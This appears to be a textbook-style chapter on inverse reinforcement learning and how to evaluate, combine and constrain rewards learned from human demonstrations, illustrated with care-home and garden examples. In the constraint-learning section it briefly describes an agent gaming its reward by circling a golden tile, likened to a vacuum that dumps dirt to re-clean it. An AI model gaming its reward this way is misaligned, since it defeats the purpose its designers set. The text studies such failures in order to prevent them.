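Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained new policies on several rewards, in both the original maze and one with the wall moved, and scored the policies with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Score in the original maze | Score with the wall moved |
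|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as the policy trained on the true reward. A reviewer who watched them would have approved both rewards. But new policies trained on the same rewards failed, even in the same maze. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) reports this kind of failure in other simulated tasks too. A reviewer should therefore always train a new agent on the reward instead of judging the one that came with it.

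The EPIC distance depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a misleading reward that matches the true one everywhere except at a spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. On transitions from an expert, who never goes to that spot, the distance was only 0.00005. When they mixed in transitions from random wandering, it rose to 0.40.

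They also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss of value, even in environments with different transitions. But the limit can be extremely loose, because one of its factors can be as large as the number of possible transitions, which is four million for a care home with 1,000 states and four actions. Skalse and colleagues argue that this guarantee measures loss in the wrong way, and that EPIC gives no guarantee for the worst-case loss as they define it. Their own distances do give one, but they need recalculating whenever the building changes. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that calculating EPIC exactly is feasible only in small environments, because it requires every transition.

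A care home has no true reward to compare the learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since agreement between them is some evidence that they are right. The evidence is weaker if the rewards all use the same incomplete feature list.

### How much could the robot lose?

The loss of value is still useful when nobody knows the true reward, because a program can calculate it for every reward that might be true. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in four steps:

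1. Use Bayesian IRL to sample many rewards in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations.
2. For each reward, calculate the value of its best policy and of the policy under review. The difference is the loss.
3. Sort the losses.
4. Report a high quantile, such as the loss that 95% of the samples don't exceed. In finance, this is called the *value at risk*.

Take the three possible penalties from the garden, and suppose the robot works somewhere that crossing the bed saves seven steps:

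| A crossing is as bad as | Probability | Loss if the robot crosses | Loss if it goes round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 11% | 0 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 81% | 0 | 1 |
| 12 steps | 8% | 5 | 0 |

Crossing has a lower average loss than going round (0.4 steps against about 1.25) but a higher 95% value at risk (5 against 4), so a cautious reviewer would send the robot round. At 90%, the value at risk for crossing drops to 0, and crossing becomes the better choice. The reviewer should therefore choose the quantile before seeing the results, according to how bad a mistake would be.

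The sampled quantile might be too low by chance, so with the 495 samples their settings produce, Brown and Niekum report the 478th smallest loss instead of the 471st. They also scale each list of weights so that the absolute values add up to 1, since otherwise doubling the weights would double the loss.

Tests of the method used 200 random grid worlds with eight types of terrain, and the policies came from Abbeel and Ng's projection method. The older limit in this table comes from a theorem by Syed and Schapire.

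| Demonstrations | 95% value at risk | Older limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.5 |

No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so the older limits on loss are not useful. It would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring them down to 0.94. The new limit was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of the trials.

A driving test had a single demonstration, in which the driver avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. One of the policies drove safely but preferred the right lane, another ignored other cars, and a third tried to hit them. Their values at risk were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which correctly ranks them from safest to most dangerous. A limit based on matching feature expectations ranked the safe policy worst, because its lane choices differed most from the demonstration.

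The method needs an assumption about how reliable the demonstrator is. When demonstrators acted at random a fifth of the time but the program treated them as nearly perfect, it often underestimated the loss. The method also has to solve the planning problem again for every sampled reward, which is slow in a large environment, and it can't report a loss from a feature that isn't on the list.

### Treating the reward as evidence

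Inverse reward design, the method that steered the robot round the lava, protects against some of what the tests miss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training)

where the last term is the average true reward of a robot that follows the stated weights in the training environment, and β (beta) measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. A stated weight that made no difference in training therefore tells the robot nothing, so in the fenced garden the method would treat the bed weight of zero as unknown, not as indifference.

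The robot samples reward functions that might be the true one and scores each step of a route by the lowest reward any of them gives. Comparing these rewards requires a common zero point, and setting each function's zero at its reward for an average training run worked best.

In the Lavaland experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that followed the stated reward literally touched lava much more often than robots that used inverse reward design. In a second version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the reward literally could head for the lava, while one that used inverse reward design cautiously went to a target that both sensors identified.

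A harder version had no lava feature, only 50 raw sensor readings. The cautious robot still avoided lava well if the reward used the readings directly. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target. The method also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

### Choosing what to ask for next

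If a reward fails a test, the designer needs more evidence, and some demonstrations are far more useful than others. In the garden, watching people at a bed where crossing saves nine steps would help show whether crossing is as bad as walking 6 extra steps or 12. Watching another hundred people at the original bed would provide less direct evidence.

*Active* IRL programs choose their own questions. As Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) explain in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 method by Brown and others asks about the starting point with the highest value at risk. But the robot's mistake may come much later on the route, where a question would be more informative. Another method asks where the person's actions are hardest to predict. It can keep asking about a "jail" square that nobody can leave, because every action there is equally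 good and the person's choices stay random.

Bajgar and colleagues instead ask for the demonstration that should reveal the most about whether the robot's choices are right, nearly right or wrong. They can stop asking when the loss is probably below a chosen limit. This guarantee assumes that the demonstrator's reliability is known.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose whole environments in which to collect demonstrations. Their program keeps a confidence region for the weights, which is narrower where the demonstrations are more informative. It selects the environment where another demonstration should narrow the region most. After 100 demonstrations in ten varied environments, they tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones. The worst loss was 0.13 for the active method, 0.20 for taking the ten environments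 in turn and 0.24 for staying in one. In a set of mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen by the active method were as good as 100 collected by taking the environments in turn.

The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that no ordinary square is better than another. Villin and colleagues also prove that if none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, more demonstrations in them can't remove the resulting error.

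### A driving test for robots

A care home that buys its robots may not be able to inspect how they learned. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) design a short test for such cases in *Value Alignment Verification*. They assume that the robot plans perfectly and that its reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses. Every choice the tester considers best then gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy, and most of these inequalities are redundant.

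In the garden, someone who thinks the six-step route is best can check that the robot will take it by testing whether the robot prefers six steps round the bed to eight steps round, and six steps round to four steps across. A robot that prefers six both times will take the right route. But a robot whose weights make a crossing as bad as three steps also passes both tests, and it would trample the flowers in a garden where crossing saves five steps.

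Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments can cover every environment with the same states, but only if the tester can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy in both tests. Watching the robot in a few situations can't give the same certainty. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a behavioural test of a language model reveals nothing about its behaviour outside the situations tested.

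When testers can't state their weights, a program can first learn them by asking the testers for comparisons. In a driving simulator with a simulated tester, one test needed six of the 100 comparisons and classified every reward correctly. With comparisons from real people, a pilot test was right 72% of the time, too low for deciding whether a robot may enter people's rooms.

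## Combining learned values with a task the agent must do

A care home can usually write a reward for the task it wants a robot to do, such as a point for every bowl of soup that arrives hot. It is harder to specify everything the robot shouldn't do along the way. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) note in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that most reward functions amount to "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the task half is often easy to write. Designers can therefore reserve demonstrations for teaching the robot what not to do.

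Demonstrators have less to show this way, because carers who show a robot good manners don't also have to show it the fastest route. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) adds that an agent may find better ways to combine task and manners than any demonstrator did, and that some places are too dangerous or too dull to demonstrate in. But the designer then has to decide how to combine the learned values with the task.

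### Four ways to combine them

The simplest way is to add the rewards:

R = (1 − λ) × task reward + λ × learned reward

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the learned values count. The two rewards come in different units, so the effect of a given λ depends on their scales. Suppose the garden robot loses 10 points for every step, because the soup is cooling, and the learned weights are −0.549 per step and −3.296 for crossing the flower bed. With λ = 0.5, a crossing is about a third as bad as a step, so the robot crosses the bed to save two steps. It goes round only if λ is above 0.90. If the designer had set the penalty at 1 point per step instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.48, although the task is the same.

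A designer could also merge the demonstrations. A program learns the task and records itself doing it, and IRL learns one reward from these recordings and the people's demonstrations together. In the garden, an agent rewarded only for saving steps always crosses the bed. If 13 of its runs are added to those of the 13 people, 14 of the 26 runs cross the bed, and maximum entropy IRL learns a penalty for crossing equal to 1.2 steps instead of 6. A robot with this reward takes the shortcut. With seven or fewer simulated runs, it would still go round. The number of simulated runs therefore has the same effect as λ, but people are unlikely to look for that effect there.

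Another option is to train two policies, one on the task reward and one on the learned reward, and have a program select which one to use at each step. Noothigattu and colleagues chose this because an observer can always see which policy is in use.

Finally, the designer can infer from the demonstrations what the robot must not do, and have it maximise the task reward within those limits. This needs no λ. It also rules out violations however large the task reward is, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

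### The Pac-Man study

In the video game Pac-Man, the player's character, Pac-Man, eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. Eating one of two special capsules scares the ghosts for 40 frames, during which Pac-Man can eat them for bonus points. Noothigattu and colleagues made "don't eat ghosts" a hidden rule and tested whether an agent could learn it from recordings. The conference version of their study is *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019).

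To produce the recordings, they trained an agent on the game's reward plus a penalty of 1,000 for every ghost eaten. They then recorded 100 games in which this agent took a random action 3% of the time, to imitate human error. They ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on these games, using four features. As a check, they also ran it on 100 games by an agent trained without the penalty. The table shows the learned weights multiplied by 1,000.

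| Feature | True weight in the game | Learned without the rule | Learned with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a dot | +10 | +2.44 | +2.84 |
| Wins | +500 | +138.80 | +55.07 |
| Eats a ghost | +200 | +282.49 | −970.59 |
| Loses | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

All eight learned weights have the right sign, and they clearly show the hidden rule, but their sizes are much less reliable. In the check, eating a ghost gets a larger weight than winning, when it should get a smaller one. The learned weights also make a ghost worth 116 dots instead of the true 20. With the rule, they make eating a ghost as bad as missing 342 dots, while the penalty used to make the recordings equalled 100.

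Noothigattu and colleagues report that the weights from the check lead to almost the same best policy as the true weights. This makes sense because Pac-Man can usually eat the ghosts first and win afterwards, so the order of the two rewards rarely matters. It would matter if eating a ghost prevented Pac-Man from winning.

They then trained a policy on each reward and played 100 games with each policy. The task policy, trained on the ordinary game, averaged 1,675.86 points out of a possible 2,170 or so. The norm policy, trained on the weights learned with the rule, averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The highest possible score without eating ghosts is about 1,370.

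To switch between the policies, they used a *contextual bandit*, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which pays best in which circumstances. It saw only one fact about the game, the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each move, it received

λ × (learned reward + γ × norm policy's value of the next state) + (1 − λ) × (game reward + γ × task policy's value of the next state)

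The values of the next state are there because a move that scores nothing now may lead to a ghost later.

The researchers trained the bandit for 100 games at each setting of λ and tested it for another 100. Pac-Man ate a lot of ghosts up to λ = 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. The change is abrupt because every ghost is worth about the same, so they all stop being worth eating at about the same λ. This means a designer can't use λ to reduce ghost-eating gradually. The researchers had scaled up the learned weights to match the size of the game's own, which puts the ghost weight at about −930. By a rough calculation that ignores later rewards, a ghost is worth eating if 200 × (1 − λ) is more than 930 × λ, which is true up to about λ = 0.18. The threshold therefore also depends on how the researchers scaled the weights.

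At moderate settings, the bandit learned a sensible strategy of using the norm policy whenever a ghost was scared and the task policy the rest of the time. Pac-Man therefore played carefully when it could break the norm and greedily otherwise. But this was close to the only strategy the bandit could have learned, since its only input was the distance to a scared ghost.

The test was easy in other ways too. Apart from a penalty of one point per step, the four features were exactly the ones that determine the true score, so the algorithm didn't have to discover that ghosts mattered. The demonstrations were simulated, though the researchers say they would have preferred human ones and that real applications would need them. Because the simulated demonstrator also played for points, its recordings showed how to score well as well as how to follow the rule. The norm policy was already within about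 100 points of the best score that the rule allows, so switching could improve it only a little.

### When two policies take turns

Switching between policies has a weakness that hardly shows in Pac-Man: each policy plans as if it will stay in control. Suppose a soup robot, following its task policy, heads for a shortcut through a resident's bedroom. At the door, the norm policy takes over and turns it around. A few metres away there is no norm to break, so the task policy takes over again and sends the robot back to the door. A robot that planned with one combined reward would have taken the corridor from the start.

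*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) examines how to combine two policies in a single decision. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the norm policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People often favour the middle option as a compromise. But a weighted average of the two policies never makes the middle action more likely than both of the others, because it always gives that action 1/3 and at least one of the others 1/3 or more.

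Their alternative uses a psychological model in which attention switches between the task and the norm while preferences for each action build up. In 100 random grid worlds, this model reached the goal in fewer steps and broke fewer constraints than the weighted average. However, a program generated all the demonstrations, and the researchers left experiments with human decision makers for later, so the results don't show that the trade-offs resemble people's.

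### Ethics shaping

Recording people who do the robot's exact job well is expensive. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose using recordings of people going about any business at all, on the assumption that most people behave ethically most of the time. They add a bonus or a penalty to the task reward:

- If people almost never take an action in some situation and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent gets a penalty.
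- If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely to take it, the agent gets a bonus for taking it.
- Otherwise, nothing changes.

The size of the bonus or penalty depends on how much the agent's action probabilities in that situation differ from people's. This shaping is meant to change which policies are best, unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

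Wu and Lin tested it in three simulations:

- In "Grab a Milk", a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying. The reward mentions only the milk and the time taken, so there are 48,620 equally good routes. The simulated people avoid quiet babies and comfort nearby crying ones, each with a probability of 0.95.
- In "Driving and Avoiding", a car has to avoid other cars, and the people also steer round injured cats.
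- In "Driving and Rescuing", the car can pick up elderly people with dementia who are stranded in traffic.

With ethics shaping, the robot comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it planned its route in advance. In the second simulation, the car hit far fewer cats with no significant increase in collisions. In the third, it rescued many more people but scored slightly lower on driving.

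These results show that shaping can pass a rule from recordings to an agent. They don't test the assumption about people, because Wu and Lin generated the recordings from random walks that already followed the rules. If most people in real recordings walk past someone who has fallen, the agent learns to do the same.

The method can also mistake unusual behaviour for unethical behaviour. With the confidence setting that Wu and Lin used, each extra recording of an action multiplies its odds against another action by 0.95/0.05, or 19. In the garden, nine people went the short way round and three went the long way, a difference of six, so the program would calculate odds of 19⁶, or about 47 million to one, against the long way. An agent that was equally likely to take any route would then get the same penalty for walking the long way round as for trampling the flowers. In *Learning Behavioral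 Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues also expect the method to find many constraints that aren't real, and object that a designer has to set its thresholds and penalties by hand.

### Norms without named features

Both the Pac-Man study and ethics shaping need someone to describe the situation with a few well-chosen features or states. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaces these descriptions with neural networks that take the whole grid as input. In a simulated burning warehouse, the agent's written goal is to spend time on a particular square, which could represent calling the fire brigade or putting out the fire. Lost workers wander the warehouse, and the agent can rescue them by moving onto their squares within 100 steps.

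Peschl trained an adversarial critic using ten human demonstrations of rescuing workers while ignoring the goal tile, then added the critic's score to the task reward, with weights of λ and 1 − λ. After a million steps of training with λ = 0.1, the agent both rescued workers and spent time on the tile.

Unlike the other two studies, this one used human demonstrators. But as Peschl points out, a designer could have written a reward for rescuing workers. Rescuing workers is also more a second task than a limit on how the agent does the first, so the study doesn't show that ten recordings are enough to teach an agent what to leave alone.

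A follow-up paper, *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), removes the need to choose λ by hand. A person judges which of two of the agent's runs is better, and the program uses the answer to update its estimate of the right trade-off. It chooses pairs for which either answer would rule out many possible trade-offs. To make the learned rewards comparable, it divides the reward learned from each demonstrator by the total that a policy trained to imitate that demonstrator earns.

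In one test, six people needed rescuing within 75 steps, and the written reward covered only time spent at a fire extinguisher. The program used 50 simulated demonstrations to learn to value rescues. Another program compared runs, always preferring the one that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns a reward from comparisons alone, saved 5.62 people after 1,000 comparisons but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. That method was at a disadvantage because it had neither the written reward nor the demonstrations.

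Peschl and colleagues also found that training a new agent on the adversarial rewards gave worse results, the same problem that Gleave and colleagues saw in their maze.

### Inferring a ban from forgone reward

If people keep passing up an easy gain, something is probably stopping them. *Constraint inference* starts with a known task reward and looks for what is stopping them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum entropy model, in which banning some routes sets their probabilities to zero and makes the remaining routes more likely. The best ban therefore removes the most probability without ruling out any route a demonstrator took.

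In the garden, suppose we know that people dislike walking, with a weight of −0.549 per step, but don't know about the flower bed. The model then gives the four-step route a probability of 9/13, the six-step route 3/13 and the eight-step route 1/13. All but the one person who crossed the bed avoided the four-step route, even though the model rates it the most likely. If we ban that route, the probabilities of the other two rise to 3/4 and 1/4, so each of the other twelve people's choices becomes 3.25 times as likely. Their twelve recordings together become 1.4 million times as likely.

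The program gains almost nothing by banning an unattractive option. If there were also a forty-step route that nobody took, banning it would barely change the probabilities of the other routes, so the program would have no reason to infer that it was forbidden. In ordinary IRL, the weight on the bed kept falling when nobody crossed it, and a ban is the limit of that fall. But nine of the twelve people walked only two extra steps to avoid the bed, and the other three only four, so the recordings don't show whether they would have crossed it to save fifty.

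If the thirteenth person's recording is included again, the ban makes that walk impossible. The recordings as a whole then have a probability of zero, so the program rejects the ban because of one careless walker, even though the other twelve were careful. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

With many possible bans, forbidding everything that nobody did would give the best fit. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one ban at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stopping when another ban would hardly improve the fit. They prove that these bans remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

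The first test used a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The program found forbidden squares, a forbidden type of square and a forbidden move. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would have no reason to make that move. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program had already learned the task reward from walks without the obstacle, and it inferred from the new walks that something was in the middle. It also banned three squares that were free.

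### Learning limits with a neural network

Checking possible bans one by one works only in small environments. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Their program repeats two steps. It trains an agent to earn as much task reward as possible within the current limits, and then lowers the scores of things this agent does but the expert doesn't. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) writes the second step as

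new constraint = the c that maximises [agent's average total of c − expert's average total of c]

where c is 1 in forbidden states and 0 elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues also add a small charge for forbidding things, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to.

One test resembles the example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to clean it up again. An agent is supposed to drive round a track and earns 3 points whenever it enters a golden tile, but it scores more by moving back and forth over one tile. After learning from an expert that drove round the track, the agent did the same. The method also worked for a simulated four-legged robot whose state takes 113 numbers to describe.

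They then gave the limits learned from that robot to two others, a simple moving point and a copy of the robot with two disabled legs. Both did as well as experts. Limits from two comparison methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade too much, and the robots earned less reward than ones with no limits. The absence of violations therefore doesn't show that a method has learned the right limits.

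In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) note that earlier tests used hand-crafted environments and manually generated demonstrations. They offer a common set of tests, though trained agents still supply the demonstrations. They also offer a method that gives a probability for each candidate constraint instead of one best guess. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers extensions to unpredictable environments, small numbers of demonstrations and several agents at once. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) study the whole set of constraints that fit an expert's behaviour, and choose where the learner should explore to narrow it down. Work from 2026 includes *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference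 using Inverse reinforcement learning* and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*.

### Limits that sometimes give way

Some norms have exceptions. Glazier and colleagues ask whether a driver should keep to the speed limit in an emergency. The usual way to loosen a limit is to allow a budget of violations:

maximise the average task reward, provided that the average cost of violations ≤ α

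Setting α = 0 makes the limit a hard constraint. With a budget of one intrusion per ten rounds, a soup robot may occasionally enter a room uninvited, but it will do so where this helps the task most, which may not be where a carer would see an emergency.

Glazier and colleagues use penalties instead. They learn a full reward by maximum entropy IRL and subtract it from the known task reward:

penalty = task reward − learned reward

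In the garden, if the task reward is −0.549 per step, the remaining penalty for crossing the bed is 3.296, equivalent to six steps. The thirteenth person no longer spoils the result. Because the penalty is what remains after accounting for the task reward, it is also in the same units as that reward. Nobody has to choose λ, but the designer has to know the task reward.

They tested this in nine-by-nine grids where moves failed 10% of the time, each violation subtracted 50 points, and an ordinary step subtracted 4. With 100 simulated demonstrations, the program almost never added a constraint that wasn't there. When they changed the layout and gave the program 50 new demonstrations, it learned faster and its agent earned more points if it started from the penalties it had learned in the old grid.

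In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) have the agent estimate how promising each action is by combining the expected task reward with a judgement of how safe the state is, so that it is neither too cautious nor too focused on reward.

All these methods assume that the designer has specified the task reward correctly. If carers avoid a corridor because it is draughty and the task reward doesn't mention draughts, the program will treat the corridor as forbidden. The methods also can't distinguish a rule from a physical limit. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates faster than 4 metres per second squared because of its engine. Both limits look like constraints in the recordings, so any new car that learned from them would adopt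 both. A car with a better engine could safely accelerate faster, but it would still have to obey the speed limit.

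## Learning from people whose values differ

The methods so far treat all demonstrators as having the same weights, which is unlikely in a care home. Suppose talkative carers stay to chat after handing over the soup because they think the residents are lonely, while quiet carers leave at once because they think the residents want peace. The feature "stayed to chat" then has a positive weight for the talkative carers and a negative weight for the quiet ones.

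### Pooling everybody's recordings

Suppose the weight on chatting is +2 for talkative carers and −2 for quiet ones, and each carer chooses as the maximum entropy model assumes. Talkative carers then chat on 88% of visits and quiet carers on 12%. If the two groups are the same size, the pooled recordings show chatting on half of the visits, and the program infers a weight of zero. Anyone reading that weight would think the carers had no preference, although they all have a strong one.

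If six carers in ten are talkative, the pooled rate of chatting is 58% and the weight is +0.31. A robot that maximises this reward chats on every visit, so the quiet carers' preference has no effect on its behaviour.

Pooling can also lose information about how strongly people feel. Suppose nine carers give chatting a weight of +0.5, the tenth gives it −10, and all ten choose equally consistently. The nine chat on 62% of visits and the tenth practically never does. The average of the ten weights is −0.55, but the pooled rate is 56%, which gives a weight of +0.24. Once an objection is strong enough to stop someone from chatting completely, a stronger objection doesn't change the recordings.

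### When people vary around a shared reward

Pooling makes more sense if people basically agree. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each person's weights are a shared list plus some random noise:

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

Here w* is the shared list of weights and ηᵢ (eta) is person i's deviation from it. Each person's deviation is drawn independently from the same distribution. The motivation is an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. People who know the rules of their language still make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and Rawls thought that people also share moral rules which they follow imperfectly. In the model, though, each person acts perfectly on their own slightly wrong weights.

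The benchmark is the *uniform mixture*, a policy that picks one of the teachers at random for each run and does what that teacher would do. If a program closely matches the average feature totals in the recordings, it does about as well as the uniform mixture under the shared weights. This follows from the same argument as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, and both their algorithm and maximum entropy IRL qualify. With one recording per person, enough people means

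n ≥ 72k ln(2/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

where k is the number of features, ε the tolerance and δ the acceptable chance of failure. For a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, this comes to about 27,000 people. With γ = 0.99, each recording also has to last about 340 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the number of people may be large, but point to an earlier system for ethical dilemmas that used data from 1.3 million.

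Matching the mixture is worthwhile only if the mixture is good. Its expected shortfall from the best policy is provably bounded if extreme deviations are rare. The bound grows with the size of the noise and, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of features. Recording more people doesn't remove the shortfall, because the people added deviate as much as the others.

The shortfall can be large even in a simple case. Here is one of their test problems in care-home terms. A carer can help a resident to eat in three ways, and two features matter:

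| Way of helping | Comfort | Independence | Worth with shared weights of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a little | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Do everything | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Leave the resident to manage | −1 | 2 | 1 |

If individual weights vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, only about 35% of carers choose to help a little. An agent that chooses each action as often as the carers do scores 1.35 on average instead of 2.

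A more sophisticated program can do better here, because the carers who do everything and those who do nothing deviate in opposite directions from the same centre. Noothigattu and colleagues wrote one that searches for the shared weights that would produce the recorded split. With 500 simulated people, it reliably found the best option even in some versions where hardly anyone chose it. But it works only for single decisions and assumes the noise follows a bell curve.

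No algorithm can promise to beat the uniform mixture in every case. To show this, the researchers add two more features and construct a problem in which two different lists of shared weights both split people evenly among three options, but the best option depends on which list is true. Even unlimited recordings couldn't show which list that is. The result surprised the researchers, who had tried hard to prove the opposite.

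The theorem is least helpful when people really disagree. We could model the talkative and quiet carers as sharing a weight of zero, with noise of 2 in either direction. The mathematics allows this, but nobody holds the "shared" view, and the noise is so large that the guarantee means little. Syed and Schapire's method, which can improve on its demonstrators, doesn't solve this either, because it requires knowing whether each feature is good or bad, and the teachers here disagree about that.

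### A cooking game with two groups of players

A designer who expects groups to differ can learn a separate reward from each group's recordings. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States. Earlier research had suggested that Latino participants would be more altruistic.

The participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. A soup takes three onions and earns its chef 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. The chef on the right has to walk much further for onions. The chef on the left can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time away from cooking. Participants started on the left. They did not know that a program controlled the other chef, which called for help whenever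 it passed the bridge empty-handed.

In this first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants 0.14. They then swapped kitchens for a round, and a random half of them received help from the other chef. In round three they returned to the left kitchen, and those who had received help shared significantly more than before, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in round one.

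To train the agents, the researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 pieces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it on the bridge or in a pot. In 476 of them, the player gave the onion to the other chef. One agent learned from the Latino participants' pieces and another from the White participants' pieces. For comparison, two more agents were trained, one only on pieces with sharing and the other only on pieces without it. All four used maximum entropy IRL with a small neural network as the reward function. The network's inputs were 18 numbers describing the chef's position and the onions' locations.

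The *sharing ratio* summarises each learned reward:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing an onion / average reward per step when cooking with it

The rewards are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) had posted a preprint of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, which gives these ratios:

| Training data | Sharing ratio |
|---|---|
| Only pieces without sharing | 0.43 |
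| White participants | 0.45 |
| Latino participants | 0.65 |
| Only pieces with sharing | 0.78 |

The published article describes the same order. The ratio isn't the proportion of onions an agent gives away. Even the agent that saw only sharing has a ratio below 1, partly because sharing and cooking have features in common, such as holding an onion.

The researchers also worked out how much three features contribute to the rewards learned from Latino and White participants. Onions in the pot have a value of 1 in both rewards, which makes sense because everybody was trying to make soup. The other chef having an onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino participants' reward and 0.08 in the White participants' reward. An onion on the bridge is also worth more in the Latino participants' reward, at 0.38 compared with 0.12 in the preprint.

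### Testing the agents elsewhere

The first transfer test used six new kitchens, made by moving the counters, onions and starting positions. Without further training, the reward learned from Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six. The ratios don't always fall when helping takes more effort, though. In the preprint, this reward's highest ratio, 0.81, comes from a kitchen where helping takes more steps than cooking.

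The second test, which is new in the published article, is about donating money. One agent starts with 5 units and another with 2. At each of 100 steps, both lose 1 unit, or 2 with a probability of 20%. Every so often the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives 2. The first agent decides at each step whether to donate a unit.

To carry the learned values over, the researchers manually matched "onions in pot" to "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource". Each agent earns 1 point whenever it has money and 0.27 or 0.08 points whenever the other agent does, depending on which group's values it learned. It loses a point if it runs out. Each agent then learned a policy for its reward. The agent with the Latino participants' values donated more often, even when the researchers changed the length of the game or the probabilities of the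 expenses.

That result follows almost directly from the numbers. The agent loses 2 points for each step it is broke, counting both the lost reward and the penalty. Ignoring later steps, a donation that saves the other agent from being broke is worth making if it raises the donor's risk of being broke by less than 13.5 percentage points with a value of 0.27, or less than 4 with a value of 0.08. So the test shows that a learned number can guide behaviour in a new task once a person has decided what it corresponds to, but not that the number describes the participants' generosity with money, because no participants played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and say that a mismatch would mean the agent was culturally misaligned. They mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving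 tradition.

### How much of the difference is cultural?

Sharing varied widely within each group. The standard deviations in onions shared per soup were 0.28 for Latino and 0.21 for White participants, two to three times the gap between the averages. According to a footnote in the preprint, gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8% of the variance in sharing. An agent that learns a group's average will therefore be wrong about many of the group's members.

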